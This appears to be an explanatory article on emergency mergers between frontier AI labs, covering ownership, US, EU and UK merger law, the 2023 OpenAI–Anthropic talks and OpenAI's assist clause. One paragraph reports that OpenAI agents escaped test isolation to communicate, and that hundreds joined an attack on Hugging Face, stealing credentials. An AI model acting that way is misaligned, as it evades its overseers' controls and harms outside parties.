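# Emergency mergers between frontier AI labs

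## Background on AI labs, kinds of crisis and merger law

In an emergency merger, two frontier AI labs agree to combine, or a government orders them to, within days or weeks because of a crisis. A frontier lab ("lab" for short) is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, but no merger followed.

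Whether the law would allow an emergency merger between frontier AI labs is a separate question from whether the merger would make AI development safer. A court might block a merger that would have reduced the danger, or regulators might allow one that left a single company with far too much power. Competition authorities look mainly at prices, quality and innovation, and hardly consider the chance that a model does serious public harm.

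### Who owns and controls the labs

The main American labs in late 2026 are these:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft is a large shareholder.
- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a public benefit corporation with shares on the stock market. A trust elects most of its directors, and its seven founders hold a majority of the general shareholder vote.
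- Google DeepMind is a division of Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet.
- Meta runs its AI lab in-house, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes.
- xAI is part of the rocket company SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls.

China's strongest developers are not far behind. Alibaba is a listed company, DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Moonshot AI is a start-up with Alibaba among its investors.

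A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. OpenAI took this form in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics, reviewed in September 2026. OpenAI's foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The foundation must give written approval before the company sells or merges material assets, and must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. On safety and security matters, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial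 interests. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI cannot merge unless the foundation agrees, but that check is weaker than it looks because almost the same people sit on both boards. In September 2026 the only foundation director who was not also on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the foundation's safety committee. The agreements required a second such director by late October, and OpenAI had not yet named one. The written approval would therefore come largely from people who had just backed the deal as company directors. For a merger that has to close over a weekend, the 21 days' notice to outside officials is probably the more serious obstacle.

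Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 19, 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed, but voting power in the company is not proportional to financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the offering, describes the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects a majority of the board through a special class of stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus, reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general shareholder vote fills the other three seats. A single share, which belongs to a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of that general vote. The trustees choose their own successors.

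Under Delaware law, the board of the company being sold and then its stockholders must ordinarily approve a merger. A buyer of Anthropic would need approval from the board, most of which the trust elected, and then from the founders. But if the founders cannot form a majority among themselves, their share is voted in proportion to the votes of the ordinary shares, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The ordinary shareholders would then in effect decide in the founders' place.

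The same article describes a limit on the trust. For one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice and put the matter to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is plausible, since the founders' three seats and that one seat make a majority of the seven-seat board, although the power to refuse a candidate is weaker than the power to choose one.

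Some large investors have money in more than one lab. Zinner puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, both in stock that carries no general vote. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, according to *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026). Microsoft also bought non-voting Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the stock market offering. Google owns part of a rival to its own lab, and Microsoft would be an investor on both sides of a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic.

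### Three kinds of crisis and four responses

A control crisis is a fight over who runs a lab. OpenAI had one in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave.

In a financial crisis, a lab can no longer pay its debts or raise money. The best examples of emergency mergers for this reason come from banking, such as the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS in March 2023. Such a crisis is imaginable at an AI lab because the labs' bills are so large. Zinner reports that Anthropic has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic is nowhere near such a crisis, since it expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, but a lab with commitments that large would quickly be in trouble if it couldn't raise new money.

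A safety emergency arises when a model, or the pace of development, seems to threaten serious public harm. OpenAI disclosed a possible example in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 of its AI agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another during tests, found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. A lab can face this kind of emergency even if it has plenty of money and an undisputed chief executive.

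That difference matters to a competition authority because a lab that is out of money can argue that it would have left the market anyway, which lawyers call the failing-firm defence. A solvent lab with a boardroom quarrel or a dangerous model would find that much harder to argue. The safety case for merging also depends on the kind of crisis. In a financial crisis, a merger determines who gets the models and the staff. In a control crisis, it changes who decides how careful to be. In a safety emergency, it is meant to stop or slow something dangerous.

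A full merger, which puts both labs under one owner and one board, is one of four responses to a crisis. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large firm licenses a lab's technology and hires most of its staff without buying the company, as Microsoft did with the start-up Inflection in 2024. A lab can also stop competing and help a rival while both companies stay separate. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to do this for a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI, and the promise was still on its website in September 2026.

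The remaining response is an agreement between labs to slow down. AI companies have asked the US government for an exemption from competition law so they can agree on limits to development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has doubted the sincerity of companies that seek this exemption while also calling for more safety regulation, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A lab that slows down alone, as OpenAI did for a time in August 2026, does not need the exemption, because the law on agreements applies only when two or more parties agree.

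### The law on mergers

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a US statute of 1914, forbids a company from acquiring the stock or assets of another if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The word "may" means the government need not prove that harm is certain. Because the section covers assets and sets no minimum stake, it can in principle reach a licence-and-hire deal or a minority shareholding. The FTC and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice enforce it. The parties to a large deal must notify both agencies and then ordinarily wait 30 days before closing, although the agencies can end the wait early.

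To judge how concentrated a market is, the agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms, with each share *s* in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, their part of the sum goes from a² + b² to (a + b)², so the index rises by 2ab.

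Under the merger guidelines of December 2023, the agencies presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. They also presume this if the firms' combined market share is more than 30%, according to the National Law Review. The previous guidelines, from 2010, required an HHI above 2,500 and an increase of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

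A merger between any two of seven or fewer equal-sized labs would be presumptively illegal. If two of *n* equal labs merge, the index afterwards is 10,000/n + 20,000/n². With seven labs that is about 1,837, just over the threshold, and with eight it is about 1,563. With six it is about 2,222, which triggers the presumption under the current guidelines, issued in 2023, but would not have done so under the 2010 guidelines. Real labs are not equal in size, and their shares depend on how the market is defined. Ranking them by chatbot subscriptions would give a different order from ranking them by sales of model access to businesses.

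After a change of government, the leaders of both agencies confirmed in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines would stay in effect (JD Supra, *Here to Stay?*). In January 2026 an FTC lawyer said the agency was relying on them for AI deals (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*). They were still the current text in late August 2026, when *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (Snyder, 2026) examined how the agencies had used them. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and merging firms can try to rebut the presumption.

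Snyder found that the agencies had not sued under section 7 to block any of 41 deals by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft between January 2024 and June 2026. Snyder's explanation is that the newer theories in the guidelines, such as the harm from buying a start-up that might one day become a serious rival, are very hard to prove when a deal is announced. A merger of two leading labs might not pass as easily. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, already compete for the same customers, so the agencies could rely on the much older argument from market shares.

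### The law on agreements, and the rules in Europe

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. It matters most for labs that stay separate but help each other or slow down together. Under the per se rule, US courts condemn certain agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, without hearing any justification. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms.

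Even then, only benefits to competition count. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Labs that want to work together also have less official guidance than before, because the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into what should replace the guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

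The European Union and the United Kingdom have the same division between mergers and agreements:

| | Mergers | Agreements between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| US | Clayton Act, section 7: may substantially lessen competition | Sherman Act, section 1 |
| EU | Merger Regulation: would significantly impede effective competition | Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union |
| UK | Enterprise Act 2002: substantial lessening of competition | Competition Act 1998, Chapter I |

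The European rules differ more in what counts as a merger. The EU regulation applies when one company gains control of another. The British authority can intervene at a lower level, which it calls material influence, and again if that influence grows into control. According to Vaithyanathan, the authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control, and so concluded that it had no merger to review. Authorities in four jurisdictions examined eight deals between large technology companies and AI firms, and nearly all fell outside merger law. A full merger of two labs would be covered, but a looser rescue might not be.

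The EU may also soon change how it reviews mergers. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reports that the European Commission planned to finish new merger guidelines by the end of 2026. In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers at Slaughter and May expect the draft guidelines to give more weight to efficiencies that merging companies can show. Even if they do, a safer model might not count as an efficiency.

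### The two safety arguments

The argument for merging starts from race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to spend less time on safety for fear that a rival will overtake them. A merger may reduce this pressure by leaving fewer developers in the race. The merged lab might also have a longer lead over its next competitor, and could use part of that lead for testing.

The argument against mergers between labs is that they concentrate power. Whoever controls the most capable AI may gain great economic, political or military power from it. Each merger leaves that control in fewer hands, even if the merged lab's leaders are more careful than their rivals.

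## OpenAI's board and Anthropic in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and by the end of the weekend it had talked to Anthropic about a merger. The talks failed, and Altman was reinstated within five days. The crisis was over control of the company. OpenAI had money and customers, and the directors did not say that any model was dangerous.

### The five days

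The board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were independent directors. Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her claims with the other people involved.

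On the Friday, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that Murati would be interim chief executive. It gave no details (Fortune, 2023). The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he then said he would quit. In an interview that December, summarised by Fortune (2023), Toner said the board dismissed Altman over a lack of trust, not AI safety.

The board then looked for a permanent replacement. Stephanie Palazzolo reported in a newsletter for The Information that it approached at least four people: Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub; Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI; Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. When it approached Amodei, the board also raised the idea of merging OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei turned the job down, and on Sunday, November 19, Shear accepted it on an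 interim basis.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced within hours that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research team. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, according to Fortune's *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). The next day Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match the employees' pay.

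Late on Tuesday, November 21, the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Investors led by Microsoft had pressed for this outcome, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (2023).

### Conflicting accounts of the merger talks

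The Information broke the story on the Monday, citing one person with direct knowledge. It reported that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. It was unclear whether the proposal had led to any serious discussion. Dastin and Dugar, citing two people briefed on the matter, reported for Reuters in *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* that Amodei had declined both the job and the merger.

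That was nearly all the public knew until Sutskever's deposition was released in the autumn of 2025. In it, he described two calls on the Saturday or Sunday. On the first, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The second was with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled them "expressing their excitement" and describing practical challenges. The discussions went on "extremely briefly", and the proposal lapsed because of obstacles Anthropic had raised.

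Toner disputed parts of this in a social media post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. In video testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026, she said that the board had discussed both a merger and Amodei's appointment, and called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto's (2026) live log for The Verge. The jury found for OpenAI and Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but its verdict did not depend on the dealings between the two labs.

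The two news reports from 2023 indicate that OpenAI's board proposed the merger. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had contacted the other first, and had heard only speculation that it was Anthropic. Marketing AI Institute writes that Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, which is more than he said in the transcript. Toner denies in her post that she made the call with Anthropic happen, but does not say who did. The board as a whole probably approached Anthropic, since it was looking for a chief executive that weekend and had contacted several other candidates, but no public testimony establishes which director made the contact.

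The accounts conflict most over who favoured the merger. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. In her post, Toner says it is false that the others supported a merger. But Sutskever couldn't remember for certain whether anyone had argued for it, and Toner conceded in her trial testimony that she thought it worth considering. Supporting a merger and being willing to consider one are close enough that two honest people could remember the same call differently.

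There are reasons to be careful with both witnesses. OpenAI's lawyer, not Musk's, asked the questions about Anthropic. She had just asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had ties to Daniela Amodei's husband, and about an article of Toner's that praised Anthropic. The questions seem designed to suggest that the directors who dismissed Altman favored a rival. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying for his lawyers. Toner has an obvious interest in not being remembered as the director who tried to hand OpenAI to a competitor.

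Anthropic's reported excitement is easier to reconcile with its refusal, since Amodei may well have liked the idea of running both labs and still concluded within a day that it couldn't work. In every account, Anthropic ended the talks. Its reasons are unknown, because Sutskever said he did not know what the practical obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute suggests that they were the labs' complex agreements with investors, but this is a guess, not testimony.

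The turmoil at OpenAI that weekend also helps explain why the board considered such a drastic step. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos* says that the whole executive team was threatening to resign and that Murati, whom the directors had counted on to steady the company, became unwilling to stay on as interim chief. This is a weak source, an automated summary of an AOL article on the trial, but if it is right, the board turned to Anthropic after its first plan had failed. That would fit Sutskever's view that the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process.

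### The approvals a merger would have needed

Suppose that Amodei had said yes on the Sunday. The two companies would then have needed most or all of these consents:

| Consent | Ordinary time | Can it be faster in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Both boards | Hours to weeks | Yes, but haste invites lawsuits against directors |
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California, for the nonprofit | No fixed period in 2023 | Yes, if they choose not to object |
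| Microsoft | As long as it takes to negotiate | Yes, if Microsoft is willing |
| Anthropic's investors | A day by written consent, weeks with a meeting | Yes |
| US antitrust agencies | 30 days, and often many months more after an in-depth request | By law yes, but the agencies had suspended the practice |
| European Commission, if it has jurisdiction | 25 working days, then 90 to 125 more for an in-depth review | It can lift the duty to wait |
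| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | 40 working days, then 24 to 32 weeks for an in-depth review | It can decide early, and firms can close first at their own risk |

The reviews can overlap, so the total time is closer to the length of the longest review than to the sum of all of them. European review periods don't include the weeks or months of informal talks with the authority that usually come first.

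Without Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's board had four members, and three votes would have been enough to approve a merger. Anthropic's directors faced more legal risk from a quick decision than OpenAI's did. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of a company after a two-hour meeting, without properly informing themselves of its value. Delaware companies have since been able to shield directors from most damages for carelessness, but a shareholder can still ask a court to halt a badly prepared deal before it closes.

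OpenAI's parent was a Delaware charity that operated in California and controlled the for-profit business. Delaware law does not allow a charity to merge into an ordinary stock corporation if that would end its charitable status, so the likelier course was to combine Anthropic with the business and leave the charity in control. The directors would still have had to show that the terms served the charity's purpose. The attorneys general of both states can sue when a charity's directors misuse its assets. No fixed period applied to their review, so they could have said within a day that they had no objection or gone to court months later.

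*Big Tech-Small AI Partnerships*, by Groza and Oudin, says Microsoft held a 49% stake in OpenAI's for-profit business with no governance rights attached. But Microsoft may have been able to veto a merger. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, describes notes that Amodei kept while working at OpenAI. In 2019 he wanted any Microsoft investment to let OpenAI keep its charter promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could veto the kind of merger this might require. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of an article in The Atlantic, also says Amodei insisted that Microsoft get no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI, and that Altman replied that Microsoft would not agree.

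Both reports of the veto are second-hand. Microsoft and OpenAI had also renegotiated their contract by 2023, so the veto may have changed or disappeared. If it survived, few people outside OpenAI knew more about it than Amodei, and it may well have been one of the practical obstacles he raised, though this is speculation.

**Anthropic's investors.** Holders of a majority of Anthropic's voting stock would have had to approve a merger, and private investors usually also negotiate a separate say. Delaware law lets a private company collect these consents in writing in a day, but getting the investors to agree would probably have been harder. Amazon had announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion and become Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Google was also an investor. OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively, so a merged lab would have had conflicting commitments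 to the three largest cloud companies.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the US antitrust agencies and wait 30 days before closing. In 2023, companies could file once they had signed a letter of intent. If OpenAI and Anthropic had managed to file on Monday, November 20, the initial waiting period would have ended on December 20.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act makes companies wait before completing a large merger so that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department can review it. The agencies routinely ended the wait early for deals they judged unlikely to harm competition, but they suspended this practice from February 2021 to February 2025, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed an exception in November 2023. The act sets a shorter wait of 15 days for certain sales out of bankruptcy, but OpenAI was solvent and could not use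 that rule. Its solvency would also have made it hard to argue that it was a failing firm.

A quick clearance was unlikely on the merits anyway. The agencies can issue a second request, a demand for documents and data that extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have complied. These investigations often take most of a year. Suppose OpenAI had half of the relevant market. Its share alone would have put the HHI at 2,500 or more. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' percentage shares, so merging with any rival that held more than 2% of the market would have added over 200 points, enough for the agencies to presume harm under the guidelines then in force. Under the stricter guidelines released on December 18, two days before the first waiting period would have ended, a rival with a little over 1% would have been enough.

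The European Commission reviews mergers when the companies' sales pass certain thresholds, the lower of which requires combined worldwide sales of more than €2.5 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together were well short of this in 2023, and Anthropic did not open its chatbot to EU users until May 2024. The Commission could therefore have reviewed the merger only if a national authority had referred it. At the time, it accepted referrals even from authorities with no power to review a deal themselves, a practice the EU's Court of Justice ended in September 2024.

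Where the Commission does have jurisdiction, companies may not close a deal before it clears it. Article 7(3) of the Merger Regulation lets the Commission grant a derogation, which is permission to close during the review. The Commission weighs the harm that waiting would do to the companies and to third parties against the threat to competition, and it can attach conditions. It granted a derogation in June 2017, when Santander bought the failing Spanish bank Banco Popular overnight. Derogations are rare and have mostly gone to companies in financial trouble. A lab whose staff were about to leave could have argued that waiting might destroy what the buyer was paying for, but the labs were close competitors, which would have weighed against a derogation.

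Britain was more likely to review the merger, since Anthropic had launched its chatbot there in July 2023. Companies do not have to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a merger or get its approval before completing it. But the CMA can order them to keep their businesses separate while it investigates, and can make them undo the merger afterward. Its inquiries can be slow, and the one into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI lasted from December 2023 to March 2025.

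### Why the labs could not act as one before clearance

The companies could not legally avoid these delays by announcing the merger, putting Amodei in charge and seeking the approvals later. Competition lawyers call this gun-jumping. Until a merger closes, the two companies are still competitors, and the authorities may block it. If the companies have already pooled their customers, secrets and staff, blocking the merger comes too late to restore competition.

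In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act forbids a buyer to take control of the other company's business before the waiting period ends. Section 1 of the Sherman Act also covers any agreement between the two companies on prices, customers or output, just as if they were not planning to merge. The companies may plan how they will combine, and they may let a small walled-off team study sensitive data. The contract can also stop the seller from doing anything unusual, such as selling a division. For two AI labs, the forbidden steps would probably include handing over the weights of unreleased models, moving researchers from one lab to the other and deciding jointly which model to release.

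In January 2025 the oil companies XCL Resources, Verdun Oil and EP Energy agreed to pay $5.6 million, the largest American penalty for gun-jumping. The FTC alleged that XCL and Verdun had taken over decisions at EP, the company they were buying, before the waiting period ended, and that EP had stopped new drilling as a result. A lab that, before clearance, told its merger partner to stop a training run would be doing something rather similar. In a safety emergency, stopping that run might be the whole reason for the merger. The partner remains free to stop the run on its own, which is legally safer.

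The American fines for merging before the waiting period ends would not deter a frontier lab. In 2023 the maximum was $50,120 a day, or about $1.5 million for a full 30-day wait, while OpenAI was preparing an employee share sale that valued it at around $86 billion. Rivals and customers could also sue for triple damages under the Sherman Act, and a court could order the companies to separate. European fines can reach 10% of worldwide sales. The European Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million in 2018, partly because its contract to buy PT Portugal let it veto ordinary business decisions before the Commission had cleared the deal.

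Appointing Amodei without a merger would have needed no premerger filing, only the board's vote and his acceptance. But he would have had to leave Anthropic, because Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions where they compete very little. That ban applies immediately, with no waiting period that could be shortened. The version in Sutskever's testimony, in which Anthropic's leaders would run both labs, was therefore the hardest to carry out quickly.

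### What has changed since the 2025 restructuring

Four directors could no longer decide such a deal over a weekend, because the foundation now owes the attorneys general 21 days' notice. In 2023 the attorneys general could object to a deal but had no guarantee of hearing about it beforehand. They got the notice period and their other terms because OpenAI needed their cooperation. OpenAI made its commitments before Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said that the state would "not be in court opposing" the restructuring (Fortune, 2025).

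Microsoft is probably less of an obstacle to a merger than it was. It came out of the restructuring with about 27% of OpenAI, too little to block a merger with its votes alone, although a contract could still give it more say than its shares do. According to Grande AI Hub's *OpenAI Traded the AGI Escape Hatch for an AWS Account* (2026), the two companies amended their agreement in April 2026 to end Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights, so OpenAI can now sell its products through Amazon's cloud. That removes much of the conflict between the labs' cloud contracts. The amendment also dropped a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI.

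Other changes since 2023 would slow a merger down. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Delaware law requires at least 20 days' notice of a shareholders' meeting on a merger, on top of the weeks it takes to prepare the documents. Both labs have grown far past the EU's thresholds, so the Commission would have to review the merger. The American agencies are granting early termination again, but they would be very unlikely to grant it for a merger of two of the strongest AI developers. Even if everyone cooperated, a merger agreed today would take at least a couple of months, and a contested one could take more than a year.

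### Why the staff and Microsoft could move faster

OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, appoint Amodei and put the company up for merger, and nobody successfully challenged that authority during the five days. But the board had no way to keep the company together for the month or more that a US merger review would have taken. California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the staff could have started at Microsoft within days. The staff's letter threatening to leave appeared on the third day after the dismissal, and even a premerger filing made that morning would have started a 30-day waiting period.

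Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was in effect a competing bid for the company. Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's technology and was running its models, so hiring the staff would have given it most of what a buyer wants. It would not have needed the approval of OpenAI's board, and job offers do not trigger a premerger filing. Four months later, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in much the same way.

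The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* argues that Microsoft used its hold on OpenAI's infrastructure to gain more control without facing many of the legal consequences of a takeover. This seems right about the source of Microsoft's leverage, but Microsoft gained little formal control. It received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024. Antitrust agencies also had somewhat more legal power than the article suggests. Groza and Oudin point out that US courts read the word "assets" in the Clayton Act very broadly and have applied it even to a licence to distribute a television series. The agencies could therefore have investigated a mass hiring combined with a technology licence, though only after the staff had moved.

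The employees' power also weakens the safety case for this particular merger. At a meeting that weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would go against its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in substance, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible reading of a charity's duties, because the mission was to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner's claim would be true, but thought it was definitely not true then.

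Merging OpenAI with Anthropic against the wishes of OpenAI's staff would not have reduced the number of leading AI developers. Anthropic would have received OpenAI's name, contracts and model weights, but most of the people who built the models would have gone to Microsoft with Altman, taking OpenAI's ability to build advanced models with them. Amodei, who had left OpenAI partly because he thought it was commercialising its technology too fast, would have controlled one large lab. Altman would have run another inside Microsoft, which had far more money and was not controlled by a charity.

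## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist another project

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research lab with no products. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details of this promise, known as the assist clause, to "case-by-case agreements" and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

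OpenAI's board approached Anthropic in 2023 as part of its search for a new chief executive. The assist clause is for a different situation, a safety emergency that OpenAI could see coming. OpenAI has never announced invoking the clause.

### The terms of the clause

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned". The most natural reading is that the other project must share the aims in the rest of the charter, which include spreading the benefits of AGI widely and avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". If so, it matters who owns a lab and what they plan to do with AGI. "Safety-conscious" could refer to a lab's attitude, its written policies or its record, and a lab can do well on one and badly on another. The charter is older than Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, so OpenAI did not write these terms with its closest current rival in mind.

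"Comes close to building AGI before we do" could mean that the other project gets close first, or that it looks likely to finish first. The word "success" in the suggested trigger is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and all three are equally likely to get there first. If "success" means building AGI at all, all three meet the condition, and the clause gives no rule for breaking the tie. If it means being first, neither rival meets the condition, because each has at most a one-in-three chance. At most one project can have a better-than-even chance of being first, and in a close race there may be none.

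The definition of AGI is also ambiguous. A model that could do most office jobs but no manual work might or might not "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI did not say who would decide whether the condition holds. Presumably its board would, and it would need the foundation's approval for anything like a merger. OpenAI would therefore judge whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, even though it would have to give up much of its business if the answer were yes.

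It also did not say what assistance would involve. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) sorts the possibilities into two groups. Some need the other lab's cooperation, such as a joint venture, joint research or a merger. OpenAI could do others alone, such as slowing its own work, dismissing researchers or moving them to safety or applied research. Strictly, acting alone would fulfil only the promise to stop competing, although having one fewer rival would give the leading lab some help.

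The rest of the charter partly supports this promise and partly works against it. OpenAI considers its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes an earlier, blunter remark by Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". But the charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. After years of trying to stay ahead, OpenAI may not be good at noticing when it should stop competing.

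### The charter since the restructuring

OpenAI's original restructuring proposal, from December 2024, did not mention the charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on keeping it. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

On April 26, 2026, six months after the restructuring, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They contain no promise to stop competing or to assist anyone. The closest passage is under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is much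 weaker than the 2018 promise to leave the race and help the leader, because Altman expects occasional cooperation, after which OpenAI would continue its own work. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief said in September 2026 that the company was working with Anthropic and Google on safety, which fits the new wording better than the 2018 promise.

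In discussing democratization, Altman also commits OpenAI to resisting the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". A merger of two leading labs would be the most drastic way to keep the promise to assist another project, but it would be hard to reconcile with this commitment.

Altman promised to be transparent about changes to OpenAI's principles, but did not mention the charter or say whether the new principles replaced it. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning Altman's. The charter, including the assist clause, was still on its website in September. The group Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission, which it had not yet published, to confirm that it remained committed to the clause and explain what it had done to prepare for it. OpenAI is probably keeping the charter online because its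 agreement with California requires it to, and probably follows the newer principles in practice, but it hasn't said so.

Other commitments from OpenAI's early years have disappeared. The restructuring ended OpenAI's commitment to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Willison (2026) noted that the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft appeared to end on April 27, 2026, the day after Altman published the new principles. Fortune (2026) reported that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings no longer includes the word "safely".

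### Whether Anthropic has met the condition

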